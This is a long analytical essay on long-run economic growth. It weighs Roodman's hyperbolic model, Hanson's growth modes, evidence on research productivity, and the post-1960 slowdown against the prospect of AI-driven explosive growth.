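Roodman had hoped that adding chance would make infinity merely possible. It became almost certain because the model contains hardly anything that could stop a large economy from growing. Losses are tiny, and a bad shock only delays growth that would otherwise speed up. The 1 in 10^69 figure, however, assumes the equation is right. Roodman notes that his simulations include the randomness of history and the imprecision of the estimates, but not doubt about the model's structure. That doubt is by far the largest source of uncertainty, so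 the figure isn't a usable estimate of the chance that growth will level off.

Other choices of data change B but still leave it well above zero. Extending the series back to 1 million BCE gives a B of 0.63 and a median date of 2041. That fit and the one for the shorter series both use one observation per decade after 1950. With annual figures, B falls to 0.43 for the shorter series and 0.52 for the longer one, whose median date becomes 2060. Roodman prefers the ten-year spacing, which raises B, on the defensible grounds that annual figures include recessions and recoveries, which could make growth look less dependent on size than it is.

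When the model is fitted to data starting in 1 million BCE, its parameters imply a 97.8% chance that an economy as small as humanity's was then would never take off. Roodman gives two possible explanations. Our ancestors may have been lucky, and if they hadn't been, nobody would be here to write their history. Or the model may be missing something, such as the Malthusian mechanism that holds income steady or the change that came with language. He thinks the model is certainly incomplete.

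For population alone, he finds a B similar to the one for output and about half of Kremer's 1.03. Changing the statistical method and the starting date can thus halve the estimated scale effect, which matters for the dispute over whether B was 1 or merely above zero. The model fails badly for income per person, which was nearly flat for so long and then rose so suddenly that the median simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE.

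### Where the model misses

On Roodman's chart, actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. This close fit is less impressive than it looks, because he chose the parameters using the same data and the simulated histories vary enormously. He therefore tried a harder test, in which he fit the model only to data before a given date, simulated forward to that date, and checked where actual output fell among the simulations.

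Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of what the model predicted from earlier data. The next two observations, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th, even though the model had by then been fitted to the early industrial figures. Observations since 1960 have been at low percentiles. If the equation were correct, the percentiles would be spread evenly and in no particular order. Three very high values in a row, followed by a run of low ones, suggest that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the curve predicts, as Roodman himself concludes.

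The size of the recent shortfall is easy to work out. Turned round, the formula for the time left gives the growth rate that a date requires, 1/(B × time left). A singularity in 2047 is 28 years after 2019:

growth rate in 2019 = 1/(0.552 × 28) ≈ 6.5% a year

This ignores depreciation and random shocks. In Roodman's data, output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. The 2047 date therefore implies that the world economy was already growing nearly twice that fast.

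The gap arises because the model calculates future growth from the size of the economy alone. A simulation that starts in 2019 therefore begins at the growth rate the curve gives for an economy of that size, however slow growth was in the previous decades. Those decades affect the result only by slightly changing the fitted parameters. If we keep B at 0.552 but start from actual growth of 3.7%, the date moves to about 2068. Even then, growth might not rise as the curve implies, since it has failed to do so for more than half a century.

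Roodman's model predicts a later explosion when it is fitted to more recent data. With data up to 2000, the median predicted date for the explosion is 2031, 31 years after the data end. With data up to 2019, it is 2047, 28 years after the data end, so the predicted wait shortened by only three years over a 19-year period. Using De Long's output series in the fit that ends in 2000 gives a median of 2022, and no explosion occurred by then.

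Johansen and Sornette had earlier used population and economic data to put the singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They took the peak in population growth around 1970 as a sign that the change of regime had begun about eighty years before that date. Roodman's population-only fit gives 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. Successive analysts have thus arrived at 2026, 2052 and 2175 for population. The dates aren't strictly comparable because the methods differ, but slower population growth pushes a fitted singularity further away.

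### Explosion or collapse

Roodman presents the model as an "outside view", based on the general pattern of history, to compare with the usual "inside view", based on present circumstances. On the inside view, world growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less this century, as population growth slows and poor countries finish catching up. He thinks comparing the two should make us less confident that growth will stay steady, but he doesn't offer 2047 as a forecast to plan by.

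Roodman's reason is partly theoretical. The standard growth model, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, produces steady growth because it assumes that technology and the labour force grow at fixed rates, whatever happens to output. Roodman uses simple arithmetic to show that growth accelerates if output feeds back into every input. In his example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In one generation, it invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input gains four units, going from 2 to 6. Tripling the inputs multiplies output by 3 × 3, to 36, a ninefold increase compared with fourfold in the previous generation.

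Steady growth is unstable in such a model. Under most plausible settings, the economy either explodes or decays. In one of Roodman's simulations, an economy that starts with 0.03117 units each of technology, capital and skills stagnates for a very long time and then explodes around 1800. One that starts with 0.03107 units of each never escapes decline. The explosion occurs even though each advance makes the next one harder, because the growing economy spends enough on research to more than compensate.

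This argument depends on the assumption that output feeds back into every input. That stopped being true of population once richer families began to have fewer children. Roodman replies that economists have no equally simple explanation for the nearly constant growth of the past two centuries, so it could be a long pause or a transition to something slower. His model can't distinguish between these.

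Instability can also lead to collapse. In the simulation where this happens, Roodman adds natural resources to the exploding economy as another input. They start out plentiful and renew by 0.1% a year, but economic activity uses them up. At first the renewal helps, and the takeoff comes about a thousand years sooner. Then the booming economy consumes resources far faster than they recover. The stock plunges, and because production requires resources, output falls to zero.

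Roodman chose the rates of renewal and depletion for illustration and didn't estimate them from data. The simulation also holds those rates fixed, so people keep depleting resources at the same rate per unit of output while the economy collapses, though real people would presumably ration, substitute or clean up. He hopes the scenario is unrealistic, but it shows that a model with the same accelerating past can end in a crash instead of growing to infinity. We can't judge which is more likely from the fit to past output, because the two simulated economies look much alike until the boom is underway.

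## Was the past instead a few separate jumps in growth?

Roodman's model predicts too little output for the century after 1820 and too much growth since 1960. A single abrupt jump in growth around the nineteenth century, with steady growth before and after it, would produce much the same pattern of errors. Historians often describe the past as long eras, each with a typical pace of growth, separated by the rise of farming and the industrial revolution. If they are right, the scale effect B was near zero within each era, and the model fits a smoothly accelerating curve to a few separate jumps in growth.

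### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson turned this description into a formula. He treats world output as the sum of several exponential terms, which he calls growth modes, each with its own starting size and constant growth rate. The fastest-growing mode starts out too small to notice, but it eventually outgrows the others and determines how fast the whole economy grows.

Suppose an old sector of 1,000 units doubles every 900 years and a new sector of 1 unit doubles every 15 years. Total output grows by 0.08% a year at first. Growth rises to 0.2% after 75 years, 2.3% after 150 years (when the two sectors are about the same size), and 4.6% after 225 years. From then on it stays close to 4.7%.

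Hanson fitted this kind of formula to 54 estimates of world output since 2 million BCE, most of them De Long's. A sum of four terms had an average error of 1.8%. The best hyperbola had an average error of 10% and went to infinity in 2004. But one of the four terms, which doubled every 58 years and dominated from 1730 to 1903, matched no obvious era and seemed to be there only to smooth the start of industrial growth. Hanson therefore tried another way of combining two modes with outputs x and y:

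total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is the ordinary sum. If a is very large, the total equals whichever mode is bigger, so the economy switches abruptly from one to the other. If a is close to zero, the change is very gradual. In the best fit, a is 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for the start of industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industry supplied farmers with better technology.

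This version, which he prefers, needs only three modes and has an average error of 1.7%:

| Mode | Doubling time | When it began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode | Growth in output during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150-fold | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250-fold | about 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140-fold | over 590-fold by 2000 |

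No economy came before foraging, so Hanson compares its growth with that of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. His industrial figures are partly a projection. When he wrote in 2000, world output was doubling about every 15 years, and in his formula he treated this as the middle of a slow transition to a doubling time of 6.3 years.

To project a further mode, he assumes the next jump will resemble the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks, which he calls a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". In his illustration, the new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it had between 2 million BCE and 2040.

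### How much can two jumps tell us?

The three estimates agree closely, but only two of the speed-ups come from economic history. If jump sizes follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the standard 95% range for the next doubling time is about three days to seven weeks when all three speed-ups are counted. Leaving out the third widens the range, which then runs from a doubling time of about an hour to no speed-up.

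The predicted doubling time also depends on the formula. Hanson's sum of four exponentials fits the data almost as well, but its jumps vary more in size, and it puts the next doubling time between 18 days and four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) gave a range of one month to four years. By 2000 Hanson preferred the formula that gave about two weeks, and the abstract of another version gives a doubling time in "days, not years".

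The industrial mode also hasn't reached the growth rate the projection starts from. In Hanson's preferred formula, growth when two modes are equal is the average of their rates, so world growth should have averaged about 5.4% a year between 2000 and 2019 and reached 5.7% in 2020. In Roodman's data, it averaged about 3.7% a year over 2000 to 2019. De Long's series includes an allowance for new goods, but adding a similar allowance to Roodman's data raises the average only to about 4.4%. If industry's true doubling time is today's roughly 23 years, the last jump was 40-fold rather than 140-fold, and the same method gives the next mode a doubling time between five weeks and seven months.

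Hanson tested his formulas using only data up to 1900. The four-term sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and output actually grew 37-fold. The preferred formula predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. This is a fair test of projecting growth within a mode that has already begun, but not of predicting whether a new mode will come or how fast it will be.

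His dates for the next transition are even less certain. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings of world output as foraging or farming did, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Counting doublings of each mode's own term in his model, instead of doublings of world output, gives 2067 or 2075.

We can therefore disregard the precision of "two weeks". The projection of very fast growth is more robust, because output doubles in four years or less in every version that assumes another jump like the earlier ones. Hanson states that assumption explicitly and acknowledges that the economy may be approaching limits that rule out any faster mode.

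### Did the industrial revolution have its own causes?

If each jump had its own causes, the size of earlier jumps is little help in predicting the next one. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel compares two views of the past. One is that the dynamics of growth stayed the same from the first farmers to the twentieth century. The other, which he calls a phase transition, is that economies moved from slow to fast growth within a few centuries because some barrier fell or some new feedback began. He leans weakly towards the phase transition.

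Garfinkel thinks the most likely alternative to a hyperbola is that growth in each era was irregular but stayed under a rough ceiling. Foragers who moved around couldn't accumulate much equipment. Farmers could, but they depended on limited land and on energy from plants and animals.

His most telling evidence is where the industrial revolution happened. Britain produced far more than its share of the key inventions. China had about thirty times as many people and was similarly advanced, yet historians think it made very little technological progress in the same period. If a large population were the main source of new ideas, China would have been the more likely place. Kremer's theory can partly accommodate this because it is about the world as a whole, with ideas crossing borders, but then it doesn't explain why the revolution happened in Britain, which is what historians most want to explain.

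He also points out that modern growth rates differ greatly between countries for reasons unrelated to size. South Korea's economy may have grown ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history. If bad institutions can hold back one country for decades, similar obstacles could have held back every country before 1700. The sources of growth seem to have changed too. Garfinkel recalls that Chinese growth between 200 and 1800 came largely from new crops, reclaimed land and wider markets, and less from machines.

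The economic historian Robert Allen gives one account of how such a transition could start. Expanding trade raised English wages, which gave people a reason to invent labour-saving machines, and cheap coal made the machines profitable to run. More people learned to read and calculate, organised research became profitable, and growth came to depend on innovation instead of trade. *Explosive growth from substitution* proposes the simpler cause that new technology let producers replace land, which had always limited production, with other inputs. It argues that this alone could have produced the takeoff, even without other gains in productivity.

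The change was fast by historical standards. In *The Industrial Revolution*, Clark puts English productivity growth at close to zero before the Industrial Revolution and close to 1% a year within about fifty years of 1800. He adds that no simple economic explanation for the change has succeeded.

Paul Christiano objects that a long list of differences between farming and industrial societies doesn't explain a jump. If many separate factors affected growth and each changed at its own time, growth would speed up gradually. A jump requires them to change together, which itself needs explaining. Garfinkel replies that they did change within the same few centuries, and that historians describe some of them as causing others, though he finds none of these causal accounts fully satisfying. Christiano is more willing to accept a jump at the start of farming, because total growth would speed up once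 people grew more food than they found.

The economic historian Anton Howes pointed out that a new technology's effect on total output depends on the size of the sector that uses it. A great advance in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have raised total output, because most of the economy was agricultural. A jump in measured output can therefore come long after the inventions behind it.

### What growth before industry shows

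Garfinkel began by testing Kremer's version of the growth law, in which B is 1. Roodman replied that the important question is whether B is greater than 0, since any positive value leads to a singularity. An argument against B = 1 may refute Kremer's value without refuting the acceleration. Garfinkel accepted the criticism.

He had also fitted the growth law to population estimates that end in 1700, so that the industrial revolution couldn't influence the result. The exponent came out between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. This range excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes 0, and its upper end is just below Roodman's estimate of 0.55.

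If B is 0.5, the 110-fold rise in population between 10,000 BCE and 1500 should have raised the population growth rate about tenfold, while if B is 0, the rate should not have changed. The population estimates can't distinguish between these two cases, so they are very weak evidence for either account, and Garfinkel himself gives the result little weight.

Christiano thinks comparing averages over very long periods works better than a regression. If population grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by about 13,000, which nobody believes. He acknowledges that this comparison depends on the unreliable figure for 1 CE.

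Roodman accepts that growth may well accelerate in episodes, because output in 1820 was so much higher than his model predicted. But he objects that the episodic account lacks a theory. A growth law describes how an economy changes given its present state, whereas Hanson's sum includes every term from the start. Taken literally, this implies that the seeds of industry already existed among our ancestors 2 million years ago and only needed time to grow.

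This criticism applies to the formula more than to the idea. Hanson also suggests that each growth mode needs an economy of some minimum size, density or level of technology, so a jump would depend on the state of the economy at the time. Garfinkel cites formal models in which industry overtakes farming once technology has advanced far enough.

### How large was the jump?

People who expect AI to cause explosive growth often cite the industrial revolution as a precedent. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, calculates that UK income per person grew by about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652 and by about 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913. If growth could rise fifteenfold then, the argument goes, we shouldn't rule out a tenfold rise now.

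Clancy thinks the comparison is misleading because single years with ten times the average growth were more common in the earlier period. When the industrial revolution began, years with 0.7% growth, ten times the average of 0.07%, were fairly common. Growth of 20%, ten times today's 2%, is much rarer. He therefore measures the earlier acceleration against the standard deviation of yearly growth, which shows how widely growth rates vary from year to year. By this measure, an equal acceleration today would raise growth in the most advanced economies to about 2.8%.

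How fast growth would be after another jump the size of the industrial revolution depends on whether the jump is measured as a ratio or a difference. Multiplying 2% growth by the same factor as in the industrial revolution gives about 29% a year, while adding the same number of percentage points gives about 3%, close to Clancy's figure. The ratio is unreliable because the starting rate was so close to zero that small differences in it change the result a lot. Growth rose 34-fold if the true medieval rate was 0.03%, but only sevenfold if it was 0.14%.

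Yearly variation has a different weakness. A good harvest raises income for one year, whereas a lasting rise in the growth rate compounds. Income takes about 990 years to double at 0.07% a year, but 68 years at 1.02%. People living in 1700 would have seen many single years of 1% growth, but would not have known of any century that averaged that rate.

Comparing averages over decades instead of single years still gives 2.8% if each year's shock is independent of the last, because longer averages shrink the variation by the same proportion in both periods. The answer changes only if the effects of shocks last longer in one period than in the other. Harvest failures are usually followed by a recovery, while some of the output lost in a modern recession may never return. If so, medieval growth averaged over decades was steadier than its yearly swings suggest, so the industrial revolution was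 a bigger departure from it, and the equivalent today would be more than 2.8%.

Clancy's yardstick suits the argument he is answering, that people in the 1700s would have found modern growth as incredible as we find 20% a year. They had at least seen modern growth rates in single years, while we haven't seen 20%. But there is no reason harvest swings should limit how much a new technology can raise growth. The 2.8% figure shows that the industrial revolution is a weaker precedent than the fifteenfold ratio suggests, though it isn't a forecast of what AI could do.

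### Why a curve and a staircase look alike

Hanson's modes match the hyperbola closely over the long run. In his preferred fit, output doubled 8.9 times during foraging before growth sped up about 250-fold, and 7.6 times during farming before it sped up about 140-fold. A smooth curve through the same points would have a B of about 0.9, not far from Kremer's estimate for population. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) likewise reports that the industrial revolution looks almost exactly on trend when doubling time is plotted against world output, though it calls the analysis "very crude".

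The two accounts differ only over what happened between the jumps, which is where the data are worst. Hanson's smaller errors don't show which account is right, because his formulas have eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has at most three. Christiano argues that a model with more adjustable numbers should fit better even if growth followed a noisy curve. The 54 estimates also amount to far fewer than 54 independent observations. Many share a source, and Hanson finds that the main errors are swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so neighbouring estimates tend to be off in the same direction.

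Researchers who favour jumps don't agree on when they happened. In *Additive Growth* (2023), Philippon studies total factor productivity (output per unit of all measured inputs combined). He finds that it rises by roughly the same amount each year, rather than by the same percentage, and that this amount has increased in a few distinct steps. He and his co-authors report further support for constant yearly amounts in *Is Growth Additive?* (2026), including evidence from professional forecasts. If this is right, the percentage growth rate falls after each step until the next one raises it.

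| Source | What it measures | When growth stepped up |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, four-term sum | World output | 4700 BCE, 1730, 1903 |
| Hanson, preferred formula | World output | 4856 BCE, 2020 |
| Philippon | Productivity | About 1650, 1830, 1930 |
| Clark | English productivity | About 1800 |
| Halperin | Output per person | About 1750, 1870, and later |

These series measure different things, so the dates of their jumps needn't match exactly. But several modest jumps spread over three centuries are hard to distinguish from a smooth acceleration, and each additional jump makes it harder.

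Separate regions could supply more independent observations. Garfinkel collected radiocarbon studies in which population growth seems to have surged in different regions when intensive farming began there, and Roodman called this his favourite part of the essay. Christiano suspected that researchers may have dated the start of intensive farming by looking for the surge, and Garfinkel couldn't rule this out. Roodman considered fitting his model to individual regions. However, he found the series for the Americas too short and uncertain, and Eurasia is so large that its series nearly duplicates the world's.

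A participant in the discussion traced much of the disagreement to whether people measure time in years or in doublings of output. If growth tends to change after a certain number of years, every century is equally informative, so the long, slow farming era dominates the record. Recent centuries matter most if growth tends to change after a certain number of doublings. In Roodman's series, the period from 10,000 BCE to 1500 contains 96% of the years but only 7.4 doublings, while the period since 1500 contains 8.1.

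### What each account predicts

The estimated odds of another jump also depend on whether we measure time in years or in doublings of output. Two jumps in 12,000 years would suggest a chance of about 2% per century. Two jumps in 15.5 doublings, with output now doubling every 23 years, would suggest about 40% per century. Starting the count earlier than 10,000 BCE lowers both figures, and two jumps are too few to show which unit is right. Garfinkel thinks that on an episodic view, the chance of at least one more jump ever happening should still be above 50%.

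Rejecting the hyperbola doesn't rule out explosive growth. Cold Takes' *a note on historical economic growth* argues that if better data undermined Roodman's smooth curve, a good replacement would probably still give a substantial chance of an explosion this century. Roodman adds that Hanson's reasoning, if extended, leads back to a singularity. If each mode lasts about nine doublings and is 150 times as fast as the last, a mode that doubles every two weeks or so ends within five months, the next lasts about a day, and the total time for all the modes that follow is finite. That requires the pattern to continue through many more jumps, and we have seen only two.

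If each jump had its own causes, we can't estimate the odds of another from past growth rates, and the forecast depends on whether a comparable cause exists now. *Explosive growth from substitution* suggests that AI replacing human labour could be such a cause, but finds that current data give little indication of how close that is.

The accounts also imply different warning signs. If growth is hyperbolic, the growth rate of the whole economy should rise as output does. On Hanson's account, that rate can stay flat while a new sector grows quickly within the economy. If a sector that doubles every year makes up 1% of output, it adds about one percentage point to total growth. Three years later it makes up nearly 7% of output and adds almost seven points. But a fast-growing sector is weak evidence that a new mode has begun. Computer hardware had already been doubling every one to two years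 for decades when Hanson wrote, and he notes that such sectors almost always slow down as the size of the rest of the economy begins to limit them.

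## Did growth stop accelerating after about 1960?

Growth in world population and world output peaked in the 1960s or early 1970s and then slowed. If a single law of accelerating growth governed the whole record, growth should have accelerated most sharply in the past sixty years, which are also the years with the best data. Researchers disagree about why growth slowed and whether the slowdown will last.

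### When each series turned

World population growth peaked at 2.28% a year in 1963 and had fallen to 0.84% by 2025, according to UN figures in StatisticsTimes (2025). This peak is five years earlier and slightly higher than in the figures Roodman used. Growth has slowed mainly because people have fewer children. IISD, a sustainable-development institute, reports from the UN's 2024 projections that women have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990. In more than half of all countries the average is below 2.1, roughly the number that keeps a population steady where few children die.

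According to UN DESA's *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024), UN demographers expect world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. A decade before the report, they put the chance of a peak this century at only about 30%. Economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of 9 billion in 2056, as the Chinese outlet Red Star News reports in *New study* (2026). They think world fertility may fall below replacement level in 2026, which no war or pandemic has ever caused.

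Growth in world output began to slow at about the same time. Maddison estimates that output grew about 4.9% a year between 1950 and 1973 and about 3% a year over the next quarter-century. In Roodman's data, growth recovered to about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, still well below the rate of the post-war boom. Output growth is roughly population growth plus growth in income per person, so the fall in population growth since 1963 has by itself lowered output growth by about 1.4 percentage points.

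In the most technologically advanced economies, growth stopped accelerating long before 1960. Halperin describes growth in output per person rising from 0.01% a year to 0.1% around 1750, 1% around 1870 and then the modern 2%, where the US rate has stayed. Roodman puts the US average since 1820 at 1.7%. World output kept accelerating until the 1960s partly because population growth was still rising and poorer countries were adopting technology that richer ones already had. The end of this acceleration in world output therefore doesn't mean that innovation in the leading economies suddenly slowed in that decade.

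### How firmly can we date the break?

Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, puts the break at about 1955. He plots 1 divided by world output against time. If the scale effect B is 1, this gives a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. Maddison's figures follow such a line from the year 1000 to about 1955, then bend away from it. The line reaches zero in 1972, and if output had stayed on it, growth would have been 5.8% a year in 1955, 10% in 1962 and 20% in 1967.

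He fits similar curves to each region:

| Region | Years on the curve | Singularity | After leaving the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1000–1955 | 1972 | Slower |
| Western Europe | 1500–1900 | 1929 | Slower |
| Eastern Europe | 1000–1890 | 1915 | Slower |
| Former USSR | 1–1870 | 1897 | Slower |
| Latin America | 1600–1870 | 1910 | Slower |
| Africa | 1820–1950 | 1972 | Slower |
| Asia | 1000–1950 | 2040 | Faster for a time, then back towards the curve |

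Four of the six regions had stopped following their hyperbolic curves by about 1900, half a century before the world as a whole did. A sum of hyperbolas with different singularity dates isn't a hyperbola, so the world may have followed its curve until 1955 partly because faster growth in some places offset slower growth in others.

The statistics behind these fits are weak. Nielsen gives no standard errors or measures of fit. He starts the world curve in 1000, which leaves out the estimate for 1 CE, which is 77% above the fitted curve. Plotting reciprocals makes recent errors hard to see, because the same percentage error moves a point about 44 times as far in 1000 as in 1950. For example, Maddison's estimate for 1913 is almost 40% above the fitted curve, but the gap barely shows on the chart. Nielsen also assumes that B is 1 instead of estimating it.

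That last choice affects the date of the break. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, refers to a different curve, in which world output rises as 1/(2005 − t)², where t is the year. This corresponds to a B of 0.5, close to Roodman's 0.55. The curve implies average growth of 4.7% a year between 1950 and 1973, very close to what happened, so by this measure the break came in about 1973. Over the next 25 years it implies average growth of 12% a year, about four times the actual rate. The break therefore came in 1955 or 1973, depending on the curve, but by the end of the century output was far below both curves.

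### Why smaller families would end the acceleration

A single equation can describe both the long acceleration and its end. The economist Charles Jones proposed a version of it in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of people doing research, and δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If it is 0.5, four times as many researchers produce only twice as many ideas. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

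growth rate of A = δ·L^λ·A^(−β)

If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth that a fixed number of researchers can produce.

In Kremer's feedback loop, population rises as the cube of technology when labour's exponent is two-thirds. If a constant share of people have new ideas, L^λ rises as A^(3λ), and the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(3λ−β). Growth accelerates as long as β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is less than 3λ.

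Once richer people choose to have fewer children, L no longer rises automatically with A. If the number of researchers stays fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(−β). This is the hyperbolic growth law with a negative B, so growth slows as technology improves.

Steady growth is possible only if the research workforce keeps expanding. Call the growth rate of technology g and the growth rate of the research workforce n. More researchers push g up at a proportional rate of λ·n, while the growing difficulty of research pulls it down at a rate of β·g. These cancel when

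g = λ·n/β

g moves toward this level whether it starts above or below it. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because people produce the new ideas, but the long-run pace depends on workforce growth, which the model takes as given. Doubling the number of researchers once would speed up growth for a while, but sustained growth requires a workforce that keeps growing.

### How much harder have ideas become to find?

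In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured how much research the United States needed to keep growing. They divided spending on research and other intellectual products by the pay of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could hire. This number rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year. If each researcher had remained equally productive, the growth rate of total factor productivity should have risen 23-fold too, but it fell by a little less than half. Research productivity, defined as this growth rate per researcher, therefore fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year.

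National totals could be misleading if researchers run into difficulties with old products but keep opening up new fields, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at individual technologies. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but the industry now needs more than 18 times as many researchers for each doubling as it did then, so research productivity has fallen by 6.8% a year. It has fallen by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. In company records, which are less reliable, it fell at more than 85% of firms, by about 10% a year on average. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. *Infinite Growth* (2022) uses this figure in a wider argument about the limits to growth.

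The claim that ideas are getting "harder" to find depends on counting a constant percentage gain as one unit of progress. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that after 25 doublings, chips are some 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. Another doubling adds 32 million times as many transistors as the first one did, for about 20 times the researchers, so each researcher achieves far more in absolute terms than before. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, writing that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But whether growth will accelerate is a question about percentages, so the objection affects how we describe the finding more than what we forecast from it.

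We can use these figures to estimate β. If λ is 1, research productivity falls β times as fast as technology rises. Research productivity fell by 5.1% a year, and according to Philippon, US total factor productivity has risen by about 1.45% a year since the Second World War. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a β of roughly 3.5. If the research workforce grew only as fast as world population does now, at 0.84% a year, productivity growth would settle at 0.84/3.5, or about 0.24% a year. If the workforce stopped growing, productivity growth of 1% a year would halve in about 29 years.

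This estimate is hard to reconcile with growth in the distant past. With λ at 1, Kremer's loop accelerates only if β is below 3, so a β of 3.5, taken literally, means that growth before industrialization shouldn't have accelerated. Roodman's point that growing inputs can outweigh growing difficulty holds only up to a limit, and the modern estimate is close to that limit. The estimate may well be too high, because official statistics miss much of the tinkering that produced new technology before companies had research departments. Research effort therefore probably grew by less than 23-fold.

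### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

Philippon finds that productivity rises by roughly the same amount each year, which suggests that percentage growth at the frontier has been slowing since World War II. If US total factor productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That increase amounted to 2.45% growth in the first year but only 0.9% by 2019, when the level was about 2.8. Had productivity kept growing by 2.45% a year, it would have reached 5.7 by 2019.

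Philippon tested the idea by fitting a straight line and an exponential to the data up to 1983 and using each to forecast the years to 2019. The two fit the early data about equally well, but the straight line gave much better forecasts. Across 23 countries, the exponential's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger than the straight line's. In a later test, Callum Jones, Philippon and colleagues initially gave the exponential a 90% weight and updated it as US data came in. The evidence was inconclusive until the late 1960s, but by about 1980 nearly all the weight had moved to growth by constant amounts.

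Most of the evidence comes from the slowdown of the 1970s. Rich countries went through that slowdown together, so the 23 countries provide far fewer than 23 independent tests. An exponential whose growth rate dropped once would look similar, but Callum Jones and colleagues allowed the growth rate to change and still found that growth by constant amounts did better. They couldn't reject a curve that bends upward only slightly.

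Unlike Bloom and colleagues, Callum Jones and colleagues infer that existing technology neither helps nor hinders new discoveries, which means that β is about 1 in the equation. The yearly gain is then δ·L^λ, which is constant only if the effective research workforce is constant. But measured research effort rose 23-fold. If that measurement is even roughly right and more researchers do produce more ideas, β must be well above 1. Both papers are still evidence against hyperbolic growth, because neither finds that percentage growth rises with the level of technology.

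When productivity rises by a constant amount each year, output per worker rises by larger amounts over time because firms invest in more equipment as productivity improves, though its percentage growth still falls towards zero. The yearly gain in productivity can also jump. Callum Jones and colleagues estimate that it more than tripled between the 1930s and 1950, after factories had adopted electricity on a large scale. Neither model would have predicted that jump, so a model's good forecasts since 1950 are little guide to whether another will come.

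### An S-curve, a pause or a detour?

Korotayev expects the slowdown to last. He studied two lists of major turning points, from the origin of life or of the galaxy to modern computing. One was compiled by the physicist Theodore Modis and used by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The turning points come faster and faster, and hyperbolas fitted to the two lists reach infinity in 2027 and 2029. Korotayev compares these dates with 2026, when von Foerster's population curve reaches infinity. Population growth began to fall short of that curve decades before 2026. He concludes that the dates mark the point at which a long acceleration gives way to a long deceleration, rather than an explosion in technology. For both population and output, he dates the start of that change to 1973.

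Each hyperbola accounts for 99.9% of the variation in its list, but this is little evidence about the future. People compiling such lists choose the events, and they know far more about the recent past than about the Precambrian. Korotayev has many objections to the choice and dating of the events, and thinks coincidence explains much of the close agreement between the dates. A hyperbola also contains no slowdown, so he has to rely on other evidence for one, mainly the history of population.

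Modis likewise thinks complexity grew fastest around 2000. In *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, LePoire argues that change will continue after the turning point, but more slowly and with less strain on society. In earlier work that Korotayev quotes, LePoire suggested that only half of the discoveries have been made at the midpoint of an S-curve. He attributed the slowdown to more expensive energy, scarcer resources, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics and the cost of looking after the environment.

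On an S-curve, yearly additions rise until the midpoint and then shrink. Population has passed that point. It grew by almost 90 million people a year in the 1980s and by about 70 million in 2025. World output has not reached it. In Roodman's data, output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so yearly output rose as much in those 19 years as in all of previous history. Its growth rate has stopped rising, but exponential growth also has a constant rate, so there is no sign yet of the ceiling that an S-curve requires.

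In *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) instead attributes the change to the end of accelerating population growth. His essay, which draws on conversations with Paul Christiano, plots the doubling time of world output against the years remaining until 2020. The points fall almost in a straight line towards zero until about 1960, then level off. The end date is arbitrary, but he finds a similar pattern when he plots doubling time against the size of the economy. Population growth had to stop accelerating eventually, even without smaller families, because people can't have children at an unlimited rate.

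Machines replaced some of the missing people, since one person with a tractor can do the work of many. But "tractors can't invent things", as Alexander puts it, so more output no longer automatically led to more inventors. The way Bloom and colleagues count researchers helps explain why. A richer country spends more on research, but it also has to pay its researchers more, so the same share of its income hires the same share of its people. Alexander thinks growth would start accelerating again if people found another way to turn money into researchers, and he suggests that AI might provide one.

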